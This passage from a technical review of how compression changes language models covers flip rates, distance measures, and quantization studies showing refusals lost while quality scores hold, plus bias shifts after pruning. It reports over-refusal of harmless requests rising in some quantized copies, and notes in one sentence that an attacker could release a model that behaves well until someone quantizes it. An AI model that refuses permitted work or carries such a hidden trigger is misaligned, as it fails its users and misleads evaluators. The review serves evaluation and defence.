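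Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose that quantization shrinks margins in rough proportion to their size. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland's summary of this work, the fitted shrinkage predicts flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. Shrinkage alone can't change an answer, because a positive margin multiplied by 0.8 is still positive, but it leaves a smaller margin for other errors to overcome.

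Other tests support the prediction of flip rates more than they support the proposed mechanism. When Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya's weights, a straight-line relation between the old and new margins predicted flip rates to within 1.1 points, but the margins had shifted by a roughly constant amount instead of shrinking. Shewale and colleagues did see margins shrink with one quantization method, but adding this shrinkage to their formula improved the predictions in only 17 of 30 settings, which is hardly better than chance.

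None of these formulas predicts whether the changes will help or hurt. Shewale and colleagues tested the reward models on maths problems with wrong solutions that another model had written to be persuasive. Simple rounding to 4 bits made four smaller models easier to fool, with 146 choices getting worse and 54 better. Another 4-bit format, NF4, also did net harm to these models (73 worse, 35 better) but helped two models from a different family (13 worse, 41 better). If the changes were random noise with mean zero, there would be no reason to expect these opposite results. A developer has to test whether compression helps or hurts on the kind of problem the model will face.

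### Measuring the distance between two models

Counting flips requires running both models. Someone choosing between published copies may have to rely on the distances that their makers report. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which compares the two models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). If the original gives token $v$ the probability $p_t(v)$ at position $t$ and the copy gives it $q_t(v)$, then

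$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac1T\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)},\qquad \mathrm{TV}=\frac1T\sum_t\frac12\sum_v|p_t(v)-q_t(v)|.$$

The second formula defines total variation (TV), the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. Both formulas average over $T$ positions in the same text.

Suppose the original model gives "rock crab" 50% and "fiddler crab" 40%. The table shows what happens when compression moves probability from "rock crab" to "fiddler crab".

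| Copy's probabilities (rock : fiddler) | TV | KL | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% : 44% | 0.04 | 0.0036 | Same |
| 42% : 48% | 0.08 | 0.0142 | Changed |

Doubling the shift doubles TV but roughly quadruples KL.

Felicio tested which distance better reflects changed answers, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open language models. A flip here is any change in the most likely next token, whether or not either token is correct. The share of tokens that flipped, divided by the total variation distance (TV), had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. So if TV is 0.04, about 4% of the top tokens have probably changed.

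The reason is easiest to see if the margin $g$ is the difference in log-probability between the top two tokens and compression changes it by $\Delta g$. Let $\rho$ be the share of positions per unit of margin near zero. A flip requires a shift towards the runner-up that is larger than the margin, and about half of all shifts go the other way, so

$$\text{flip rate}\approx\tfrac12\,\rho\,\overline{|\Delta g|},$$

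where the bar means an average. With $\rho=0.2$ and an average shift of 0.3, about 3% of tokens flip. Doubling the shift doubles the number of flips, as it doubles TV, while KL grows with the square. Flips therefore grow with the square root of KL.

A similar calculation explains why the ratio to TV is close to one. If only two tokens compete and the first has probability $p$, a small shift moves about $p(1-p)|\Delta g|$ of probability between them. When margins are evenly spread, this also averages to $\tfrac12\rho\,\overline{|\Delta g|}$. Real margins are not evenly spread, and other tokens also compete, but Felicio found that these two effects mostly offset each other. Compression usually behaves this way, but it is mathematically possible to have several times more flips for the same TV.

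Another disadvantage of KL is that reports average it over tokens before anyone takes the square root. Suppose KL is 0.01 at every token of one text, while in another it is 0.25 at one token in 25 and zero elsewhere. KL averages 0.01 in both texts, but its square root averages 0.1 in the first and 0.02 in the second, so the first should have about five times as many flips. Felicio found a similar difference between real texts. In solutions to school maths problems, a few uncertain tokens account for most of the divergence, while in ordinary prose it is more evenly spread. Across models and texts, the number of flips for a given $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ varied about fourfold.

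KL still works well for comparing copies of one model on one text. It ranked a pair of copies in the wrong order only 0.2% of the time when their flip rates differed by at least 10%. For copies of different models tested on different texts, KL was wrong 10.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for TV. Felicio therefore recommends reporting TV for comparisons between reports, and counting flips directly when someone can run both models.

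Flips and TV are not always nearly equal. They were for eight models on computer code, a kind of text Felicio had not used before, but in a test of three further models, one had a median ratio of 0.91 on code. Khan and Tiwari found a median ratio of 0.92 when they rounded Laya's weights, but TV did not track flips when they deleted layers. On questions unlike Laya's training data, the median ratio across all their methods rose to 1.75.

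Some tokens in a reply can also change without changing the answer. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization of a model with 32 billion weights changed the most likely next token at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions, depending on the text. At those rates, a long reply will usually differ somewhere, but the difference may only be a synonym.

### Equal distances, unequal damage

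A distance has no sign, so it can't be used to distinguish improvement from damage. Felicio gives an extreme example from a model with 4 billion weights. Two pruning methods produced the same KL on school maths problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, looked for the same problem in copies that people actually download. They tested 28 quantized copies of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model, on tasks such as programming, mathematics and following instructions. They rewrite the identity for the change in accuracy as

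$$\Delta A=F\,(2f-1),$$

where $F$ is the rate of right-wrong flips and $f$ is the fraction of them that are improvements. With $f=0.5$ the accuracy stays the same however many answers flip.

Across all the copies, those with higher KL tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the 17 Qwen copies closest to the original, the correlation was zero, and among the 16 closest Devstral copies it was a weak −0.24. In these groups KL still correlated with the number of flips, strongly for Qwen (0.94) and moderately for Devstral (0.55), but it poorly predicted whether the flips raised or lowered the score.

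This result follows partly from the method, because Nikolić and colleagues drew the boundary of each group so that the correlation inside it was not statistically significant. Scores that close together also differ partly by chance, which no distance measure could predict. Still, most people choose among copies near the original, and KL was little help in choosing among them. KL is more useful as a warning of lower scores, since copies with a very high KL usually had them.

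### Must a copy give the same answers?

Much of the disagreement about flips is about what compression is for. Dutta and colleagues want a compressed model to be a drop-in replacement that users can't tell from the original, so every changed answer counts against it, even if it corrects a mistake. On the other view, the compressed model only has to be right as often as the original, and flips matter only if they lower accuracy or affect people or tasks that deserve special protection.

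The second view fits how people treat new models. Blagojevich and Sunderland's two uncompressed models disagree on 13.3% of the questions, far more than any quantized copy disagrees with its original. The larger model is 1.47 points more accurate, and most people would call switching to it an upgrade. Its Q4_K_M copy takes slightly less memory than the uncompressed smaller model and is about 1.45 points more accurate. A company with only that much memory available should probably choose the copy, even though it differs from its original on 1,000 of the 31,275 questions.

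Khan and Tiwari tested a case where the two goals lead to different training methods. They deleted 12 of Laya's 28 layers, then retrained one version on labels in the training data and another to imitate the original model's probabilities. On familiar kinds of questions, the version trained on labels was right slightly more often (88.1% against 87.4%) but changed more of the original's answers (9.7% against 8.6%), though the gap in changed answers could be chance. On an unfamiliar set of questions, the imitating version changed fewer answers (11.4% against 15.4%) and was also more accurate, so imitation does not always reduce accuracy.

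Sometimes only agreement between two models matters. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them. In the simplest version, the large model keeps a token only if it would have chosen the same one, so a disagreement slows generation even if the small model's token was better. Agreement also matters to developers who reuse stored answers or run automatic tests that expect exact outputs.

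In other uses, many changes make no practical difference. Shewale and colleagues had a reward model and its 4-bit copy choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems. They chose different solutions for 50.3% of the problems, but the final answers differed for only 4.5%. This was the copy whose accuracy had fallen by just 0.03 points. A flip rate based on the chosen solutions would greatly exaggerate the effect on someone who needs only the final answer, but a student who reads the working would get a different explanation for about half the problems.

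Equal accuracy also matters less to the individuals affected than to the company. If a bank's model starts sending 436 customers to the wrong department and 430 others to the right one, the second group's gain doesn't help the first. The change is real, since restarting the original model would have left nearly all of its correct answers for those 436 as they were. A sceptic can fairly reply that the original deserves less credit for those answers, because they were often near-ties and a slightly different training run might have got them wrong too.

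Developers may also depend on the original and compressed models agreeing without having planned to. A company that tests the original thoroughly and then releases a compressed copy assumes that the results carry over. Equal accuracy on one benchmark supports that assumption only for the average score on similar questions. A low flip rate is better evidence because it limits how much any other result on the same questions can have changed, but it too covers only the kinds of input used in the comparison.

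## Do quality scores vouch for a compressed model's safety behaviour?

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and test whether they do. People who compress these models often check only that the copy still answers ordinary questions well, and assume that if it does, it also refuses what the original refused. That assumption is reliable only if compression damages refusals and quality together. Quality tests contain few or no requests that a model should refuse, so a loss of refusals would be a coverage failure, and no breakdown of the quality scores could reveal it.

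### Copies that kept their quality scores and lost refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether quality scores can replace safety tests, using 51 combinations of model and storage format. The six models have between 1 and 7 billion weights. Forty combinations use llama.cpp's formats, which go down to about 2 bits per weight, and the other 11 are 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. The main quality measure is BERTScore, which estimates how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer. The safety tests include harmful requests and questions about truthfulness and bias.

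Kadadekar labels a compressed copy of a model "hidden-danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Both changes are measured against the 16-bit original, or against the least compressed copy if there is no 16-bit version. Nine copies met the definition, including seven of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
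|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S, 3-bit | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K, 2-bit | +2.39 | −12.27 |

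A developer who looked only at BERTScore would probably have approved all nine. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B also refused less often, but their quality collapsed too, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

Gains of 8 points are suspicious, though, because rounding is unlikely to make a model that much better, and a similarity score can rise when replies change in length or style. Kadadekar also ran two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and ARC, but did not use them to define the hidden-danger rows. The table is therefore strong evidence against relying on similarity scores, but weaker evidence about held-out accuracy.

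Kadadekar also correlated quality measures with safety measures within each of six models. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. No single rule linking quality to safety would have worked for all six models, but we would also expect mixed signs if quality and safety were unrelated, because six random signs all agree only about 3% of the time.

### How to count a refusal

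The size of these losses depends on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar counted them by matching text patterns and by having a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judge each reply. The drops in the table appear to come from text matching, because the largest changes based on Gemma's judgments were smaller, at 56.82 points for AWQ and 51.36 for GPTQ. For Q3_K_S, no change based on those judgments exceeded 8.18 points, so the Llama copy in that format would not be a hidden-danger row under that method. For one Mistral copy, the two methods gave refusal rates that differed by 65 points.

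A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 items, and Kadadekar reports that every hidden-danger row stayed in that category under the second judge's labels. No person checked the labels, so both judges could be making the same mistakes. The largest losses would remain despite most disagreements about counting, but those near 12 points might not.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, explain how a detector can create a drop that did not happen. Let $\pi$ be the true refusal rate, $s$ the share of refusals that the detector recognises, and $c$ the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The measured rate is

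$$m=s\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi).$$

If $s$ and $c$ are the same for the original and the copy, a detector that is better than chance can make a real change in the refusal rate look smaller, but it can't show a change where there is none. Suppose instead that both models refuse 60% of requests and $c$ is 95% for both, but the detector recognises 80% of the original's refusals and only 70% of the copy's, because the copy words them differently. The measured rate then falls from 50% to 44%, although the true rate is the same. This could have happened in Kadadekar's data, since the copies that lost refusals also began their remaining refusals with more varied phrases.

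To measure the error, Abbas and colleagues compared automatic counts with labels from two people. In a sample that deliberately included difficult cases, a typical keyword list found only a third of the refusals, partly because one family of models used curly apostrophes and the list had straight ones. Counts from a corrected list showed that 4-bit quantization lowered refusal rates by an average of 4.7 points across eight models with under 2 billion weights. After calibration against the human labels, the drop was 3.6 points, and harmful answers rose by 2.6 points. The calibration assumes that people would label similar-looking replies the same way before and after compression, but the sample was too small to check this.

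The average also hides large differences between models. Non-refusals rose significantly in four of the eight models, by up to 18.5 points, and fell significantly in none. After 4-bit quantization, over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) rose by 22.4 points in one small Qwen model and fell by 15.2 points in a larger one.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used a stricter comparison on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Kaya registered the main tests before collecting the data for them, but did so in a private repository, so outsiders cannot easily check the dates. One setting measures how often a model continues a harmful reply that already has a compliant opening. In the other, the model writes its whole reply to an adversarial prompt.

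The 8-bit copies are a null comparison, because they predict text almost exactly as well as the originals. A language model judged the replies, and the table gives the changes from the original. A positive change means more harmful or compliant replies.

| Model | Labels changed, 8-bit | Shift, 8-bit (points) | Labels changed, 4-bit | Shift, 4-bit (points) | Shift on adversarial prompts, 4-bit (points) |
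|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 | +3.8 |

(All columns but the last are for replies with a compliant opening.)

The 8-bit copies changed 3% to 10% of the individual labels, but none showed a change in the rate that was clearly different from zero. So a request that the original refused and the copy answered is not evidence of damage on its own. Random sampling, which most chat products use, causes as much variation. Two sampled runs of the same original model disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B.

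Two of the 4-bit shifts are too large to dismiss in this way. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 adversarial prompts before quantization and 34.8% after it. It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13, a net change of 41. If each of those 67 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the net change would typically have been about 8. The quantized model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so its lower compliance doesn't simply mean it became safer. That comparison was not part of the registered plan.

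Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to give harmful replies, but only when the reply had a compliant opening. The share of replies that the judge labelled harmful rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which model had written which, and estimated a much larger rise of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. Much of the disagreement was over replies that hit the length limit. Kaya counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to comply, while the judge usually did so only if the reply contained the harmful content itself. Both sets of labels support an increase in harmful replies, but its size is very uncertain.

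### The size of the rounding error or its pattern

These shifts may occur because each model has its own weakness, so that any disturbance of a certain size makes Llama-3.2-3B more cautious and Qwen2.5-3B less so. They may instead depend on exactly how rounding changes each weight. The first explanation would let a developer learn a model's tendency from one compressed copy and apply it to all of that model's other compressed copies.

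To separate the two, Kaya built versions of the models with disturbances as large as the rounding error but in different patterns. If $W$ is the original weights and $E$ is the rounding error, the 4-bit copy has weights $W+E$ and the mirror version has $W-E$. For example, if rounding moves a weight from −0.42 to −0.40, the mirror moves it to −0.44. Three more versions shuffle the errors among neighbouring weights, and another three replace them with random numbers of the same overall size. Kaya also halved and doubled the real error.

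| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, shift towards harm (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, shift in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The direction of the shift depends on the pattern of the error, not on its size alone. If size alone determined it, the six shuffled and random versions would have moved the same way as the real copy, but they averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. The mirror versions moved in the opposite direction to the real copies, and although neither mirror shift is clearly different from zero, both are clearly different from the real shift. Along the line from the mirror to the doubled error, behaviour changed roughly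 in proportion to the amount of error.

The experiment does not show that rounding errors have something special in common. Llama-3.2-3B's six control versions had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real shift is less than two standard deviations from their average. The rounding error could be one of many patterns that happen to move this model a long way. The shuffled versions, which keep the same error values, averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. With only three versions of each type, it is hard to tell whether that average is due to chance.

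The half-size error is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on quality scores. It raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only about 0.5%, but compliance had already fallen 5.8 points. Conversely, the 4-bit format MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's text prediction more than the default 4-bit format did, yet hardly changed the model's rate of harmful replies. Kaya did not run an accuracy benchmark, which might have ranked the copies differently.

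### Why audits disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B but got very different results. Kadadekar found that refusals fell by more than 20 points with each method. In Kaya's tests on adversarial prompts, the AWQ copy's compliance barely changed (+1.0 point) and the GPTQ copy complied less often (−5.2 points). Kadadekar and Kaya used different prompts and counted refusals differently. They also made their copies with different software, so the copies have different rounding errors. If Kaya is right that the pattern of these errors matters, both results could be correct. Nobody has run both tests on the same files to settle this.

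The safest method also varies from model to model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested several 4-bit methods on 1,067 difficult safety questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers to 93.1% of them before quantization, 93.3% with a method called QUIK and 89.5% with AWQ. AWQ was the safer of the two for Mistral 7B, which gave safe answers to 84.8% before quantization, 76.4% with QUIK and 83.1% with AWQ. A language model judged these answers, and it agreed with human raters 92% of the time. According to Kaya, a later version of the study covers 66 quantized models and still finds no method consistently safest.

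Kharinaev and colleagues also show that a model can pass a multiple-choice safety test without behaving safely. They tested a version of Llama that had lost much of its tendency to refuse. Human raters judged 58.7% of its answers safe, compared with 90.6% for the original. On SafetyBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about topics such as ethics, health and privacy, both versions scored 73.9%.

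Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, report some of the largest safety losses. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before quantization. After 4-bit quantization by three methods that also retrain the model, it complied with between 16.9% and 42.3%, even when the retraining examples were harmless. Its score on MT-Bench, the graded conversations that Dutta and colleagues also used, barely changed, from 6.65 to between 6.40 and 6.71. On AlpacaEval, another test of chat quality, its score fell by about 5 to 7 points from 71. The safety losses were almost as large with 8 bits, unlike Kaya's null result. Retraining is the likely reason, since it can weaken refusals even without quantization. When the retraining examples included harmful material, compliance reached 85.3%.

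A fourth method, AWQ, involved no retraining and gave a compliance rate of 42.4%. This rate is not comparable with the 0.3% because Chen and colleagues tested the AWQ copy with different sampling settings. Under those settings, the original already complied with 29.8% of the requests, so quantization added about 13 points.

Kadadekar and Kaya both found small overall changes in safety behaviour with llama.cpp's popular Q4_K_M format. Judged refusals changed by at most 2.73 points in Kadadekar's six models. Kaya found shifts of −1.2 and +2.5 points in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, neither clearly different from zero. The format uses slightly more bits than the default 4-bit one (5.0 per weight instead of 4.5), but this alone may not explain the small shifts, since another 5.0-bit format did shift Qwen2.5-3B towards harm. Q4_K_M also doesn't guarantee that safety behaviour is preserved. It changed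 11.5% and 15.8% of Kaya's individual labels, and Kadadekar rejected one of the six copies after the full set of safety checks.

So 4-bit quantization can leave refusals almost unchanged or remove most of them, and the number of bits does not predict which. In these studies, quantization more often reduced refusals than increased them, especially in the smallest models, but Llama-3.2-3B refused more after quantization. Testing the original model therefore does not establish how the quantized copy will behave. An attacker can exploit this by releasing a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it.

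### Totals that hide changes in both directions

Flips can also cancel out in the refusal rate itself. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested quantizing the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier tokens, which saves memory without changing the weights. With a 4-bit cache, Mixtral 8x7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful requests went from 37.5% to 38.4%. But the model complied with 19 of the 120 requests (15.8%) it had refused before, and it must also have refused about 22 that it had previously answered. With a 2-bit cache, its refusal rate fell to 6.6%.

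Social bias shows the same pattern. Wu and colleagues found shifts that cancelled out between sentences about men and women. Hua and colleagues found that quantization significantly changed only 11.4% of total bias scores, and that these were about equally likely to improve or get worse. In quantized copies of one 14-billion-weight Qwen model, biased answers fell by 10.3% on questions about short people and rose by 7% on questions about men.

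Hua and colleagues found their highest rate of hidden flips between biased and unbiased answers, 21%, in open-ended conversations, where a language model, Llama Guard, classified replies as harmful or not. In checks on some of the other open-ended tests, only 40% to 55% of the changes it flagged were real, so they treat their flip rates on those tests as upper limits. The multiple-choice tests did not need a judge, and on two of them 13% to 14% of answers flipped without a significant change in the total score. On average, an 8-bit method significantly changed 2% of the total scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

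### Pruning and stereotypes

In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) compared perplexity with bias in three pruned language models. They used 12,148 questions, such as which of two people did something. None of the questions contain enough information to answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". One of the two wrong choices fits a stereotype, and a model guessing at random would pick it a third of the time.

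Their most striking result is for Wanda, a pruning method based on both the size of each weight and the strength of the signals it receives. The table shows what happened when Wanda removed half the weights.

| Model | Perplexity | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.37 → 4.52 (+3.5%) | 28.2% → 51.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44 → 5.66 (+27.6%) | 14.9% → 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.94 → 13.10 (+46.5%) | 6.5% → 6.5% |

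Rath and Maliakkal emphasise Mistral, which lost very little quality but gave many more stereotyped answers, well above the rate for guessing. The other two models are just as informative, because their perplexity rose much more but their bias did not increase. A developer who chose among the three compressed models by perplexity alone would have picked the only one that had become more biased.

The results at 70% sparsity are less convincing. Rath and Maliakkal report that 47% to 59% of the questions a model had answered without bias drew biased answers after pruning, but they asked each question five times and counted a single stereotyped answer as bias. The pruned Gemma chose the stereotype 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7% of the time, about what random guessing would produce. Its perplexity had risen more than sevenfold, so it would have failed a quality check anyway.

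### Compressing without losing refusals

Several groups have tried to protect safety during quantization or restore it afterwards. Chen and colleagues use the original model to create examples of safe behaviour, then train the quantized copy on them, changing only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that this restores safety to about the original level with little loss of quality. Le instead tries to move the quantized copy's weights back towards directions associated with safe behaviour (*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*).

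Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, keep the most important weights at 16 bits and quantize the rest to 4. They score each weight $\theta$ for safety by

$$\text{score}(\theta)=I_{\text{safe}}(\theta)-\beta\,I_{\text{gen}}(\theta),$$

where $I_{\text{safe}}$ measures how strongly the loss on safety examples responds to a change in the weight, $I_{\text{gen}}$ measures the same for ordinary text, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. They add a similar score for fairness and protect the weights with the highest totals. Before this repair, they had found that quantization damaged safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. A developer who checks a repaired copy only in English could therefore miss the worst of what remains.

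### Do larger models hold up better?

Compression may cause smaller shifts in larger models, which tend to have wider margins. Al Hakim and colleagues cite two earlier results that support this. Kharinaev and colleagues found that larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods, and another study found that quantizing models with 13 billion weights had almost no effect on fairness. However, Hua and colleagues found no steady improvement with size between 0.5 and 14 billion weights, and Mixtral's refusals still flipped in both directions even though it has about 47 billion weights in total.

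The evidence about refusals is thin for larger models. Kurtić and colleagues measured the accuracy of quantized models with up to 405 billion weights, but Kadadekar's largest models have about 7 billion and Kaya's largest have 4 billion. Saying that large models are safe to compress, or that they lose refusals as small ones do, would be a guess.

Smaller shifts would also be harder to detect. In Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B, 67 of 400 labels changed. At that rate, the formula from Zhuang and colleagues implies that 400 prompts can reliably detect a shift of about 6 points. Detecting a 2-point shift would take roughly 3,300, several times as many as any of these refusal tests used for a single model.

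## Tests aimed at a suspected failure

A refusal test is a targeted test, in which someone who suspects a particular weakness prepares a fixed set of inputs to probe it and runs every model on them. The easiest targeted tests need no new inputs, because they only involve breaking down the results on the existing test set by group.

### Scores for each group

Developers who report accuracy by group often summarise it with the lowest figure, called worst-group accuracy. To judge the effect of compression, they need this figure for both the dense model and its compressed copy. Otherwise they might blame pruning for a failure that was mostly present in the dense model, as it was for blond men in CelebA.

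Small groups make these scores imprecise. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $A$ and the test set has $n$ examples of it, the standard error (the typical sampling error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on 50 examples has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so the score could easily be anywhere from 82% to 98%. Hoeffding's margin of 19 points is wider because it holds for any accuracy. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 examples. Comparing a copy with its original on the same examples helps, since only the answers that flip add noise. But even if just 2.8% of answers flip, Zhuang and colleagues' formula implies that 50 examples can reliably detect only a change of 6.6 points or more.

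Testing many groups causes a different problem, because some will score low by chance. Suppose a model is exactly 90% accurate on each of 20 groups, with 50 test examples per group. The worst of the 20 scores will typically be about 82%, and a developer could spend weeks trying to fix a group that is no worse than the others. The number of groups grows quickly once people combine attributes. Pairs of CelebA's 40 yes-or-no attributes define 3,120 groups, and testing each at the 5% level would give about 156 false alarms even if the network performed equally well on all of them.

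The usual correction is to require stronger evidence from each test. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 raises the shortfall that counts as significant from 8.3 points to 12.8 for a group of 50 examples, so the developer gets fewer false alarms but misses more real failures. It is often better to collect new examples of the worst-scoring group and test the model on those. A group that was only unlucky will usually score close to 90% the second time.

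### Finding weak groups without labels

All this requires group labels. Slice discovery methods search for groups on which the model does poorly in a test set that has correct answers but no such labels. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one that works in three steps.

It begins by converting every image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a model such as CLIP. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" get similar embeddings. Domino then divides the images into slices whose members look alike and on which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake. If $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its correct label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's answer, Domino chooses the slices $S_j$ that maximise

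$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

A large $\gamma$ favours slices with one type of error, and a small $\gamma$ favours slices whose examples look alike. Finally, Domino averages the embeddings in each slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and describes the slice with the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. For a classifier that finds birds in empty skies, the ideal phrase would be something like "sky".

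To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, they knew of a group on which the model did badly. Either the group was rare, its labels were often wrong, or the model relied on a misleading correlation. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, and the best earlier method found it in less than a quarter. On photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure.

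Domino therefore missed nearly two thirds of the weak groups, though some of the models may have had other weak groups that it did find. The test was also lenient, because it checked only whether the ten images that Domino placed most firmly in a slice belonged to the known group. Domino could therefore succeed without finding most of the group. A much simpler method, which sorts images by correct label and predicted label, did better than Domino on misleading correlations, such as chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

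Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security. It can also suggest weaknesses that don't exist, because the algorithm divides the data into slices whether or not the model has any real weakness. A developer should therefore check each suspected weakness on new images that fit the slice's description. The same caution applies to Hooker and colleagues' CIEs, though these flag disagreement between dense and compressed networks instead of errors. Because Domino searches the existing test set, it can reveal aggregation failures but not coverage failures.

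### Corrupted images

Finding coverage failures requires inputs that the test set lacks. One easy way to get them is to alter the existing inputs automatically. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 test images and keeps their correct labels. The noise and blur scores in the pruning studies come from this benchmark. The corruptions fall into four families (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), and each has five levels of severity, so a full test covers 3.75 million images.

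Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the older network that serves as a baseline. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

They express this as a percentage and average it over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be very small, makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on ordinary images (41.8% against 43.5%) but scores 104.4 overall and 134 on images with JPEG compression. Someone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would pick SqueezeNet, even though it does worse on images compressed with JPEG, a very common file format.

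A network's score can also improve just because it classifies ordinary images better. Suppose AlexNet's error rises from 44% on ordinary images to 80% in fog, and a newer network's rises from 24% to 60%. The newer network has a corruption error of 75, although fog raised both networks' error by 36 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on ordinary images before dividing the newer network's result by AlexNet's. By that measure, robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

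The average gives every corruption equal weight, but snow, frosted glass and pixelation don't occur equally often in any real camera's images. A maker of indoor cameras should ignore the snow score, and a carmaker should probably give it more weight.

A second weakness is that developers can train on the corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and ask researchers who do it to say so, because the benchmark is meant to measure how networks handle corruptions they have not seen. Earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur does not prepare a network for other kinds. A network trained on all 15 corruptions could get a high score and still fail on a corruption outside the benchmark.

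### Edits that change the right answer

Corruptions such as fog leave the correct answer unchanged, so a corruption test cannot detect a model that gives the same answer when the correct one changes. Contrast sets test for this failure. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts, in most cases the people who had built the dataset, to edit test examples slightly, usually in ways that changed the correct answer.

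One film review in the IMDb dataset says the film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience". In the edited version, the film "creates a deep connection with the audience", and a few other phrases change to match. The correct label changes from negative to positive, but most of the wording stays the same. A model that has learned to associate incidental words with bad reviews will still label the edited review negative.

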